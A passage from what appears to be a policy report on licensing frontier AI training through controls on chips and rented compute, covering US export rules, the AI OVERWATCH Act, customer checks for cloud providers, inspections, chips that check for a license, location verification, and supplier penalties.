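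| 3 | China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

Each Tier 2 country had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A company could also import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. At 40 percent of peak speed, 50,000 H100s reach $10^{26}$ FLOP in 58 days, so a country that put its whole quota into one cluster could have trained a very large model. That was unlikely, because its companies would have been competing for the chips in what Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) described as a race among importers for the national quota.

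A company could get more chips by having BIS approve its data centers in advance. One of the two kinds of authorization, the universal one, let companies based in Tier 1 build data centers in Tier 2 countries without a separate license for each shipment. But they could put no more than 25 percent of their computing power outside Tier 1 and no more than 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. According to Gibson Dunn, export law had never before contained a rule like this about where a company keeps its computers.

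The national authorization was for companies based in Tier 2, which needed a separate one for each country they built in. It would have allowed a company at least 300,000 H100s, more than six times the quota of an entire country. In return, the company had to accept detailed checks on its ownership, suppliers, staff, physical security and customers. BIS set the limits so that these companies' clusters would stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind those needed for the most advanced models.

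The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations. It covered models trained anywhere in the world on controlled chips, even by foreign companies, though Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce this. Published weights were exempt, and so was any closed model less powerful than the best published one. A developer could therefore have avoided the license by posting its weights online, where anyone could download them, including people in China.

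The quotas were never tested because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, before companies had to comply with the main provisions, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that the older controls on China and most of the Middle East stayed in place. BIS formally removed the rule only in November 2026.

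The Diffusion Rule still shows what a detailed input license looks like. An agency can turn a limit on computing power into a number of chips, divide it among countries and companies, and offer more to those that accept inspections. But the rule's conditions dealt with theft, smuggling and Chinese access. The operator of an approved data center in Warsaw would have had to protect the models there from theft, but the models' developers would not have had to show that they were safe to build.

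### The H200 licenses

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. BIS followed with a rule in January. *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (Nextgov, 2026) quotes the rule's conditions. The exporter had to show that the sale would not reduce the supply available to American customers. The Chinese buyer needed procedures for complying with export rules, including checks on its own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips' performance and security.

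Trump wanted 25 percent of the money for the government, having earlier asked for 15 percent on the H20. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for license applications, so he used a 25 percent import tariff instead. The chips come from Taiwan, and the testing requirement brings them through the United States, where customs can collect the tariff before they go on to China. The tariff also means that the government loses revenue when it refuses a license, which is a bad incentive for an agency that is supposed to judge risk.

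Export license applications are normally confidential, but the 2018 law lets a congressional committee release them when secrecy would be against the national interest. Representative Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, did so on November 19, 2026. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), he put the total requested at 3.4 million chips. By May 11, BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, in 21 applications.

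Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000 chips, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. All four companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of Chinese military companies, and together account for 31 percent of the approved chips. That list doesn't itself prohibit exports, which the Commerce Department does through its Entity List. HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026) reports that the Pentagon listed three of the four only after BIS had approved the sales.

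According to HeadTopics, BIS refused requests by ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million chips for data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

The approvals show what BIS was willing to allow, but very little about what Chinese companies received. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the records mark the approved orders as "not shipped". On July 14 BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s to China.

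The licenses BIS had been willing to grant would have let a Chinese company do a training run large enough to trigger California's law if a developer in California had done it. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so a company with 75,000 H200s running at 40 percent of peak speed could reach $10^{26}$ FLOP in 39 days. None of the published conditions limits how large a model the buyer may train.

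The records also raise doubts about the checks on buyers. Nvidia's applications named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast calls fronts for smuggling. New York Times reporters found empty offices at both addresses, according to Freedom Bunker. An agency can't check much from Washington, but a domestic licensing office could at least send an inspector to the site without asking a foreign government.

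### Renting chips in a third country

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them. In the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, partly because data centers there sold computing power to China. The October 2023 rule banned sending chips to a third country "for an entity" based in China, but didn't make clear whether that covered renting.

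BIS addressed this on November 16, 2026, with an interim rule that took effect three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a company needs a license to send covered chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the center will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The rule also covers companies with a parent there and access through a middleman. It exempts only one use, commercial recommendation systems such as those that choose videos on social media, and a company must notify BIS before relying on the exemption.

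The duty continues after the chips arrive. If a data center later wants to rent them to a Chinese company above the limit, its operator must get a license first. Operators that were already renting above the limit have 90 days to get one. Exporters also enforce a know-your-customer duty on the data center. They have to keep records of how it checks its customers' ownership, and if it refuses to explain, they must resolve the problem before shipping.

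The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates the threshold of 12 million TPP with about 750 H100s or H200s. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, that many chips would need more than ten years to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP, or 13 months to reach $10^{25}$. The threshold is low enough to also cover Chinese companies that rent chips only to run finished models or train modest ones. These companies couldn't get under it by splitting work across data centers, because the rule adds together the capacity of data centers that share a workload.

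The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if they report each month which chips they sent, how many, to whom and where. For them the rule works more like registration than licensing, since BIS gets the information but doesn't have to approve the shipment. A similar monthly report from domestic data centers would give a licensing office a register of large clusters.

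BIS's power to regulate rentals is doubtful, partly because it had treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, which also weakened its case against Anthropic. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. BIS now says the 2023 rule always prohibited such rentals. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) is openly sarcastic about this claim.

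BIS probably has the stronger position on new shipments, since restricting an export because of its intended use is ordinary in export law. Its position is weaker where the chips are already in a foreign data center and only the customer changes. The bureau can still threaten to cut off an operator's supply by putting it on the Entity List, as it did on November 23 with Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing restricted chips to China.

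### The AI OVERWATCH Act and the defense bill

The executive branch made all of these rules and can reverse them as quickly as it reversed the policy on the H20. The AI OVERWATCH Act would put part of the system into law. Roll Call's *chip export bill advances in house foreign affairs* (2026) reports that Mast's committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January. The usual route for such a measure is the defense authorization bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades.

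The text that Mast proposed for that bill in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), has two levels. BIS would have to refuse every license to send China the chips it calls restricted, which have a TPP of 21,000 or more or a very high density. AMD's MI325X is just under the TPP threshold, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips are well above it. For chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, the threshold would be 4,800, so a manufacturer couldn't avoid the restriction by designing a new chip just below 21,000.

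For slower covered chips such as the H200, BIS would have to send the proposed license to Congress at least 30 days before approving it. BIS would also have to certify that the sale wouldn't help China's military or intelligence services, reduce supplies for American buyers or weaken the US lead in computing power. Congress could then block the license by a joint resolution, but the president could veto it, so blocking a license he wanted would take two-thirds of both houses. The delay and the publicity would probably restrain the administration more than the threat of a vote.

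The June text would also cancel existing licenses for China and suspend new ones until the government sends Congress a national AI strategy. This would cancel the H200 approvals even if Nvidia wanted to use them.

Another provision resembles a license for the company that holds the chips. A "trusted United States person" could send chips to most countries without a license for each shipment. To qualify, a company would have to keep most of its computing power in the United States, limit ownership from countries of concern to 10 percent, check its customers, meet security standards, and either undergo a yearly audit or attest that it complies.

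Senator Jim Banks got a version of the bill into the Senate's defense bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The House passed its defense bill without comparable language, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). After a scandal in November over the links between Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese spy, leaders of both parties supported adding chip controls to the final defense bill.

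According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed on December 3 to include the act in a package. The package also contains the Chip Security Act, on tracking chips, and the Match Act, on chipmaking equipment. At that point negotiators had not released the final text, and neither house had voted on it.

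The length of the ban on Blackwell chips has kept changing. The January committee text set a minimum of two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026). The June text had no end date, and Lau and colleagues described the late November version as permanent. Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months. She also reports that the act contains language against remote access by Chinese AI companies, which could settle doubts about BIS's authority over rentals.

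### What chip licenses can do about training at home

Export licenses depend on where the chips are and who owns or uses them, and rarely on what anyone trains with them. BIS came closest to controlling training itself in May 2025, though its concern was still the customer and the military use. It warned that a foreign firm could be put on the Entity List for training a model for a Chinese company if the model might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

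Export rules may even increase unlicensed training in the United States. The Diffusion Rule would have required American companies to keep half their computing power in the country, and the trusted-person rule would require them to keep most of it there. Both requirements make sense as protection against theft or diversion, but they also concentrate chips in the one large market where buyers need no license.

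Congress could change this by prohibiting anyone from selling or renting large amounts of computing power to an unlicensed developer. The supplier would check the developer's license before delivery. Developers have few suppliers and buy constantly, so a company that refused to apply for a license would soon fall behind. For example, a developer that doubles its stock of chips every year has yet to obtain half the chips it will need a year from now.

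The law would need a threshold in chips rather than operations. At 40 percent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s take 289 days to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP. Requiring a license to acquire that many or more would cover every buyer able to finish such a run on H100s in less time. It would also cover companies that use their chips only to serve customers. The law could offer these companies a simpler license, but officials would then have to check that they weren't training models.

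Input licensing is weakest against a company that already owns the chips it needs. The owner of 100,000 H100s can repeat the 90-day run described earlier for as long as the chips last, and no supplier can take them back. Rented computing power is easier to control because the provider can end the service at any time. The November rule is a better model for domestic training than a license that applies only at delivery, because the rule applies again when a data center changes how it uses its chips.

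An input license is therefore useful mainly for enforcing another license. By itself, it controls who may have a large cluster. Somebody must still use the forecasts, security checks and tests described earlier to decide whether a particular training run is acceptable, and a supplier has no way to make that judgment.

#### Belfield's proposal

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes controls on both chips and rented computing power in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Companies could accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they took part in a national system of oversight. The system would first require advance notice of frontier training runs, then risk assessments, and eventually perhaps approval of each run by regulators. Data centers would report how customers used their chips, and auditors could inspect them.

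He would then apply the same principle to countries. An international AI agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country without certified regulation couldn't import advanced chips. The agreement would begin with a unique identifier for each chip and an international registry. Later stages would add random audits, security features built into the chips and records of every change of ownership.

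The main attraction is that countries would have a reason to join. A government that licensed its developers would get chips for its industry, while one that tried to attract developers with lax rules would lose access to chips. Belfield also thinks the AI chip supply chain is easier to control than the nuclear one. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list, while many steps in AI chip production involve only one to three companies.

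The Diffusion Rule was a partial trial of this idea, since it offered countries and companies more chips if they accepted American security conditions. Belfield would add the regulation of training to those conditions. The administrative work would be similar, but the United States would first have to set up its own licensing system. As of December 2026, it has no domestic system for an international agency to certify, so under a strict version of the agreement, American companies that have their chips made in Taiwan couldn't import them.

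The proposal also depends on chips staying scarce. Belfield acknowledges that the case for his institutions would be much weaker if scaling laws failed, algorithms improved significantly or developers could spread training over many sites. If China's Huawei could supply competitive chips to countries that didn't want to license their developers, those countries would also lose little by staying outside the agreement.

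## How an unlicensed training run would be noticed

A developer that trains without a license still has to get an enormous amount of computing done. At 40 percent of peak speed, $10^{26}$ FLOP takes about 69 million hours of H100 time. Somebody sold those chips, somebody supplies the electricity, and if the developer rents the chips, somebody sends it a bill. A licensing authority could collect these records and add evidence from the developer and its staff:

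| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Who bought enough chips for a large run | Resale, smuggling, and what the buyer does with the chips |
| Power use and building size | Where the large clusters are | Whether a cluster trains models or serves customers |
| Cloud customer records | How many chip-hours each customer used | Developers that own their chips |
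| Training logs | What a declared run consisted of | Runs that the developer leaves out |
| On-site inspection | Whether the chips and logs match the declaration | Sites that nobody has declared |
| Whistleblowers | The purpose of a run, including a secret one | Anything employees don't know or won't report |

### Sales records and electricity

Sales records are most useful for spotting big buyers. An authority could focus on those with at least 10,000 H100s, the threshold suggested earlier for a license to acquire chips.

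In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said that chips are usually smuggled after a legal delivery. A shell company or distributor imports them into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them to China. Some shipments contain a handful of chips, but others contain 10,000, enough for a $10^{26}$ run in less than a year. Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* describes a recent case in which Bloomberg found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center. Their maker, Gigabyte, confirmed that it had originally shipped them to a customer in Malaysia.

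A resale inside the United States doesn't produce a customs record, so a domestic register would have to cover later transfers as well as first sales, as state car title records do.

Electricity use is harder to hide. The cluster in Sastry and colleagues' example draws 25 megawatts for 20,000 chips, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip, about the average draw of an American home. A utility will notice a new customer that large. In November, according to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers there would have to disclose both their chip imports and their power use. The two figures are more useful together, because a site that uses far more power than its declared chips need is worth inspecting.

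Power use alone doesn't show whether a cluster is training a model, because one that answers customers' questions can draw as much. Hourly readings might give a hint, since customer demand tends to rise and fall over the day while a training run keeps the chips busy for weeks, but they wouldn't be proof. A site with its own generators may not even have a utility bill.

### Know-your-customer checks for rented computing power

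Cloud companies know much more, because they bill by the hour. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that these companies check their customers much as banks do to prevent money laundering.

The checks would apply only above a threshold, measured in total operations. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which only a handful of models had reached in 2023, and reviewing the number regularly. A provider can't tell from chip-hours how efficiently a customer uses its chips, but it can calculate an upper limit on the customer's compute from the chips' peak speed. An H100 at peak speed would need 28 million hours to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP, so a customer that has used fewer H100 hours cannot have reached that total. The provider would keep a running total for each customer and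 start the checks before the customer reached the threshold.

The customer would then hand over its proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, and lists of directors and senior managers. It would also identify its key staff and beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control the company or own at least 25 percent of it. For each of them, the provider would need a name, date of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number, and would check these against official registries. The customer would explain in general terms what the computing power was for and, where relevant, who else would use it.

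After that, the provider would watch for changes, such as a customer buying far more computing power than its stated project needs, or saying that it is serving a finished model when its usage looks like training. The provider would also keep records of every customer above the threshold, whether accepted or turned down, for investigators to check later.

The provider would also report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government. Egan and Heim suggest possible warning signs, such as being on a sanctions list, having strong links to a country of concern, having unclear funding, and requesting much more compute than today's leading models need. A report wouldn't automatically end the customer's access, but the government could order the provider to cut it off.

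Egan and Heim would also use these checks to enforce other rules. Under a licensing law, the provider could ask for the training license along with the proof of incorporation. An unlicensed customer would then have to lie about its purpose or keep its usage below the threshold.

A customer who lies about the purpose of an order might go unnoticed for a while. Egan and Heim concede that such statements are hard to verify, partly because some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for the provider to see a customer's data. Egan and Heim suggest looking at the type of cluster, how its chips are connected and the number of chip-hours, all of which the provider knows from the order.

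To stay below the threshold, a customer could divide its purchases among several accounts or providers. Bank customers did the same when banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, and Congress made it a crime. Cloud companies could compare their records to catch this, but Egan and Heim warn that antitrust law may limit what competitors can share. A government office that received every provider's totals could do the comparison itself. (Dividing a run between separate companies is a problem with the definition of a developer, discussed earlier under thresholds.)

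The largest gap is the companies that train on their own machines. Egan and Heim only raise the possibility of these companies keeping similar records about themselves. A company that reports on its own training has a reason to judge itself leniently, and even an independent provider may be reluctant to scrutinize a good customer.

Banking also shows that reporting rules achieve little without enforcement. American banks largely ignored theirs for over a decade, until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Reports then rose sharply. Egan and Heim cite one estimate that financial companies in the United States spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Compliance should cost cloud companies far less, because few of their customers would cross the threshold.

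#### The rule proposed in January 2024

The Commerce Department proposed a partial version of this scheme in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reports would not have covered American companies renting the same chips.

The reporting duty lost its basis when President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order. The proposed identity checks were based on a separate order that Trump signed at the end of his first term, but the proposal appears to have gone no further.

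BIS returned to customer checks with its November 2026 rule on remote access, described earlier. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer that trains models for companies from the restricted countries, even if the customer is from elsewhere. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the law as presuming that a supplier knows of a prohibited use if a data center won't share information about its customers. A domestic scheme could adopt this presumption so that a cloud company couldn't escape liability by never asking about its customers.

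### Training logs, inspections and informants

When a developer owns its chips, the authority has to check what the developer tells it. The best-known proposal, Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a Google DeepMind language model, has three parts. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, which an inspector can retrieve later. The developer keeps a log of each training run, detailed enough to show how the run produced those weights. The government tracks chip sales so that nobody can build up a large stock of chips outside the system.

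An inspector takes a sample of chips, reads their snapshots and asks the developer to show which logged run each one came from. A snapshot that fits no declared run is evidence of a hidden one. The sample can be small. If a fraction $f$ of a company's chips took part in a hidden run, and the inspector checks $n$ chips at random, the probability of finding at least one of them is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

Suppose a company used 10,000 of its 100,000 chips for a hidden training run. An inspector who checked 44 chips would have a 99 percent chance of catching the run. If the company used only 1,000 chips, the inspector would need to check 459 for the same chance. These figures hold only if every chip is on the inspector's list and each chip used in the hidden run has kept a snapshot of it.

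The inspector must also check that a log is genuine, for example by repeating short stretches of the training to see whether the weights change as recorded. Repeating 1 percent of the 90-day run on 100,000 chips would cost about $4 million at the rental price used earlier. Small rounding differences build up when many chips work in parallel, so the results never match exactly and the inspector has to allow some error, which weakens the check. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a log of this kind, called "proof of learning", in 2021, and other researchers soon showed that they could forge one with much less work than the training would have taken. Shavit presents the design as a list of technical problems to solve, so a licensing office couldn't adopt it as it stands.

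Ordinary inspections need no new technology. An inspector can count the chips, read their serial numbers and check the cabling for the very fast links that large training runs need between chips. But a count is only accurate for the day of the inspection. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that his company had examined every site belonging to Megaspeed, the suspected Singapore firm, and counted each unit. According to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), Nvidia promised in December 2025 to visit again, but in November 2026 it wouldn't say whether it had. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

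An informant can tell the authority what a training run is for, which none of these records show. A large run involves many engineers, any of whom could report it. In 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal chip exports. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* (2026) reports that informants would receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the informant every 30 days. The bill would also bar employers from dismissing or harassing people for lawful reports.

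When the bill passed the Senate, the House had not yet voted on it, and it covers only exports. Copying its rewards into a training law would also require higher fines. New York fines companies $1,000 a day for failing to register, so an engineer who exposed a company after a full year would get at most 30% of $365,000, or $109,500, which might be a fraction of a year's pay in this field.

### Chips that check for a license

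All of this evidence appears after the developer has obtained the chips, and some only after the run is over. A license built into the hardware could stop an unlicensed run. The fullest design is in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency.

One proposal would put each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a small second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could therefore measure the work and, if its owner or a government had configured it to, block it. One of the rules listed in the proposal would require an unexpired license for any computation above a set size.

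To issue a license, the authority could write a short file naming the developer's chips, the largest permitted run and an expiry date, and sign it with a secret cryptographic key. Each guarantee processor could verify the signature but not produce one. Once training started, the processors would exchange signed messages to add up the operations across all the chips, because a single H100 performs only about $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP in 90 days, far below the threshold. If the total passed the threshold without a valid license, the processors would block further work.

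How long a license lasts matters as much as the threshold. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each chip might have to install an update about every three months to keep working. If licenses also lasted three months, a developer with 100,000 H100s that lost its license just after renewal could still do $3.1 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP before the chips stopped. With weekly licenses, it could do only $2.4 \times 10^{25}$. But with short licenses, a network failure or a slow official could halt an honest company's work.

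#### How close the technology is

No developer could buy a chip like this when the report appeared in April 2025, but some of the parts existed. Nvidia's chips could already encrypt their work and prove some facts about it, though not yet for jobs spread over several chips, so these features couldn't be used for large training runs. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support such jobs. Petrie and colleagues say they are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but early versions may have to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be.

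Chips made before the change would remain outside the system. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year, they would make up an eighth of it after three years. But they would still work, and a company that expected the rule could buy a lot of them before it took effect.

Despite this, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate advanced chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Each chip would verify its license before connecting.

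#### Security, privacy and control

The chips would sit in buildings owned by the companies and countries they are supposed to restrain, and a determined government could spend years trying to open one. Petrie and colleagues propose an enclosure that erases the chip's secret keys when it detects tampering. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses inside it. They want the whole design to be public so that every side can look for flaws. That is probably the only way to get rivals to trust it, but attackers could study it too, and nobody has yet shown that an enclosure can withstand an attack by a state.

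The guarantee processor raises privacy concerns because it has access to everything going into and out of the AI chip, including a developer's most valuable secrets. The proposed solution is for the processor to encrypt this information and release only a general statement, for instance that a model took less than a certain number of operations to train. An authority could then confirm that a run was below the threshold without learning the exact total. This addresses the concern if the processor does only what its published design says, which is why Petrie and colleagues also want the factories that make it to be monitored.

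I'd expect the fiercest argument to be over who holds the signing key.

Whoever controls licenses built into the hardware could switch off much of the world's most valuable machinery by declining to renew them. In June 2026 a letter from the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models away from the public, but it could not stop the company from training. With hardware licenses, officials could have stopped that too. Petrie and colleagues answer that anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states voting together could hold the power to set the rules, and that owners could use the processors only to prove things about their work, without the processors being able to block it. These are real options, but the hardware does not determine which one a government picks.

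### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Congress is much closer to requiring something simpler, a way to tell where a chip is. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), introduced in May, gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. By July, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) had softened this by also accepting periodic audits at the buyer's site, or regular certification by an American company that all its chips were accounted for. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* records a committee vote of 42 to 0 in March 2026. Congress's budget office, CBO (2026), expected BIS to need ten more employees to carry out the bill, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

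According to Eastland, the version cleared for the defense bill in December would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. It wouldn't let anyone disable a chip that was found in the wrong place.

#### Measuring distance by delay

The electronic method relies on the speed of light. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which answers with a signature that only that chip can produce. If the answer takes $t$ seconds to come back, the chip can be no farther away than

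$$d = \frac{c \times t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers per second. Each thousandth of a second adds 150 kilometers to the limit. Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur and the server is in Singapore, some 300 kilometers away. An answer within ten thousandths of a second places the chip no more than 1,500 kilometers from Singapore, and the nearest part of China is almost 2,000 kilometers away. From Shanghai, the answer would take at least 25 thousandths of a second, and in practice longer, because signals travel through optical fiber at about two-thirds of the speed of light.

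A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to the server but can't speed it up, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply proves little, because network congestion can also cause delays. The method also fails if someone copies the chip's secret key into a device closer to the server, so it depends on the same resistance to tampering as a hardware license.

Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s. For a mandatory scheme, the rate of false alarms matters just as much. If an authority checked 100,000 chips a day and one compliant chip in 1,000 responded too slowly, it would have 100 false alarms to investigate every day. Repeating the check would remove most of the false alarms caused by temporary network congestion, but not those caused by a permanently slow connection.

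The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). Foster, who cosponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could of course meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Infobae also reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in September that signals from the chip were the cheapest of the permitted methods.

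#### Nvidia's own requirement

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025, helps customers monitor their chips. It estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked whether features like this could give the United States secret access to Chinese systems, which Nvidia denies.

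In early November 2026, Nvidia made the software compulsory for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to be official partners. On November 30, it extended the requirement to all neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. These customers will use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

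The software covered just over 100,000 chips at the time, as many as in the single cluster used as an example here. By default it doesn't send a chip's location to Nvidia or the US government, so BIS would have to ask for it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers that don't comply. The software is free and its code is public, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). One reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that he would gladly install it if it helped them get approval, but worried that the new export rules would slow honest buyers.

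For a domestic training license, location checks would help mainly by keeping the sales register accurate. Chips used for an unlicensed run in Texas would pass every check because they would be where they were supposed to be. Delay measurements are also too coarse to show whether 10,000 chips with a dozen different owners are in the same building, so the authority would still need the power records or an inspector to find out.

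## What licensing does to the incentives of suppliers

Sales records, customer checks and location reports all come from companies that profit from the customers they are supposed to report. A supplier loses the sale if it turns away a suspicious buyer, but may face no consequences if it ships the order.

### The arithmetic of a doubtful order

Suppose a company founded six months ago orders $100 million of AI servers and won't say who will use them. The supplier comes out ahead by ignoring these warning signs if

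$$M > p \times (F + B)$$

where $M$ is its margin on the order, $p$ the chance that the authorities catch and penalize it, $F$ the penalty, and $B$ the profit on future business that it would lose.

Export law gives a real figure for $F$. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section sets the maximum civil fine for each violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments have raised the $300,000 to $374,474, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* page. Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026* reports that the government skipped the 2026 adjustment.

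BIS could therefore fine the supplier at most $200 million for this order. If the margin is $70 million, the fine alone deters the supplier only when the chance of detection is above 35 percent (70 divided by 200). At 10 percent, the expected fine is $20 million, so the supplier is deterred only if getting caught would also cost it more than $500 million in future profit. The order is hypothetical, but a 70 percent margin is close to what Nvidia reports.

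Willful violators can also go to prison for up to 20 years, and a convicted company can be fined another $1 million per violation and forfeit its gross proceeds. If a court took the full $100 million in proceeds, the total would be $301 million, and just a 23 percent chance of detection would be enough to deter the supplier. But prosecutors would have to prove willfulness, which is hardest when the supplier had suspicions but asked no questions.

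The chance can easily be as low as 10 percent, because several things must happen before a supplier pays a penalty. If half of all orders like this one are smuggling, the authorities discover 40 percent of smuggled orders, and they can prove the supplier knew enough in half of those cases, the three multiply to 10 percent.

### What exporters have paid

BIS sometimes imposes the maximum fine. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252.5 million, the largest recent fine, for illegal exports to a Chinese company on the Entity List. Mondaq's *Export enforcement update* explains that this was twice the value of the sales, and that BIS settles most cases for less. The settlement also required audits and included a suspended ban on exporting. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, paid $95 million in another case.

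Small exporters can face heavier fines relative to their sales. A California manufacturer sold about $400,000 worth of brushes to two listed Chinese companies through distributors. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) puts the manufacturer's penalty at $1.7 million, more than four times the sales, though BIS suspended the fine. The maximum would have been $6.7 million, because the fixed amount applies to each of the company's 18 violations.

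Peters (2026), the head of export enforcement at BIS, told a House subcommittee that these penalties are too low to deter. He compared them with those for unlawful weapons exports, which can reach about $1.2 million per transaction. That comparison matters for small sales, but for a $100 million order, a penalty of twice the value is already far above $1.2 million.

A bill in Congress would raise the maximum penalty to $1.2 million or four times the transaction value. The chance of detection needed to deter the supplier in the example would then fall from 35 percent to 17.5 percent. Congress Docket's *H.R. 5853* (2025) records that a House committee approved a bill of this kind 44 to 0 in April 2026.

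### How much smuggling goes unpunished

Nobody knows the chance of detection, but estimates of smuggling allow a rough guess. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought computing power equal to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of that median.

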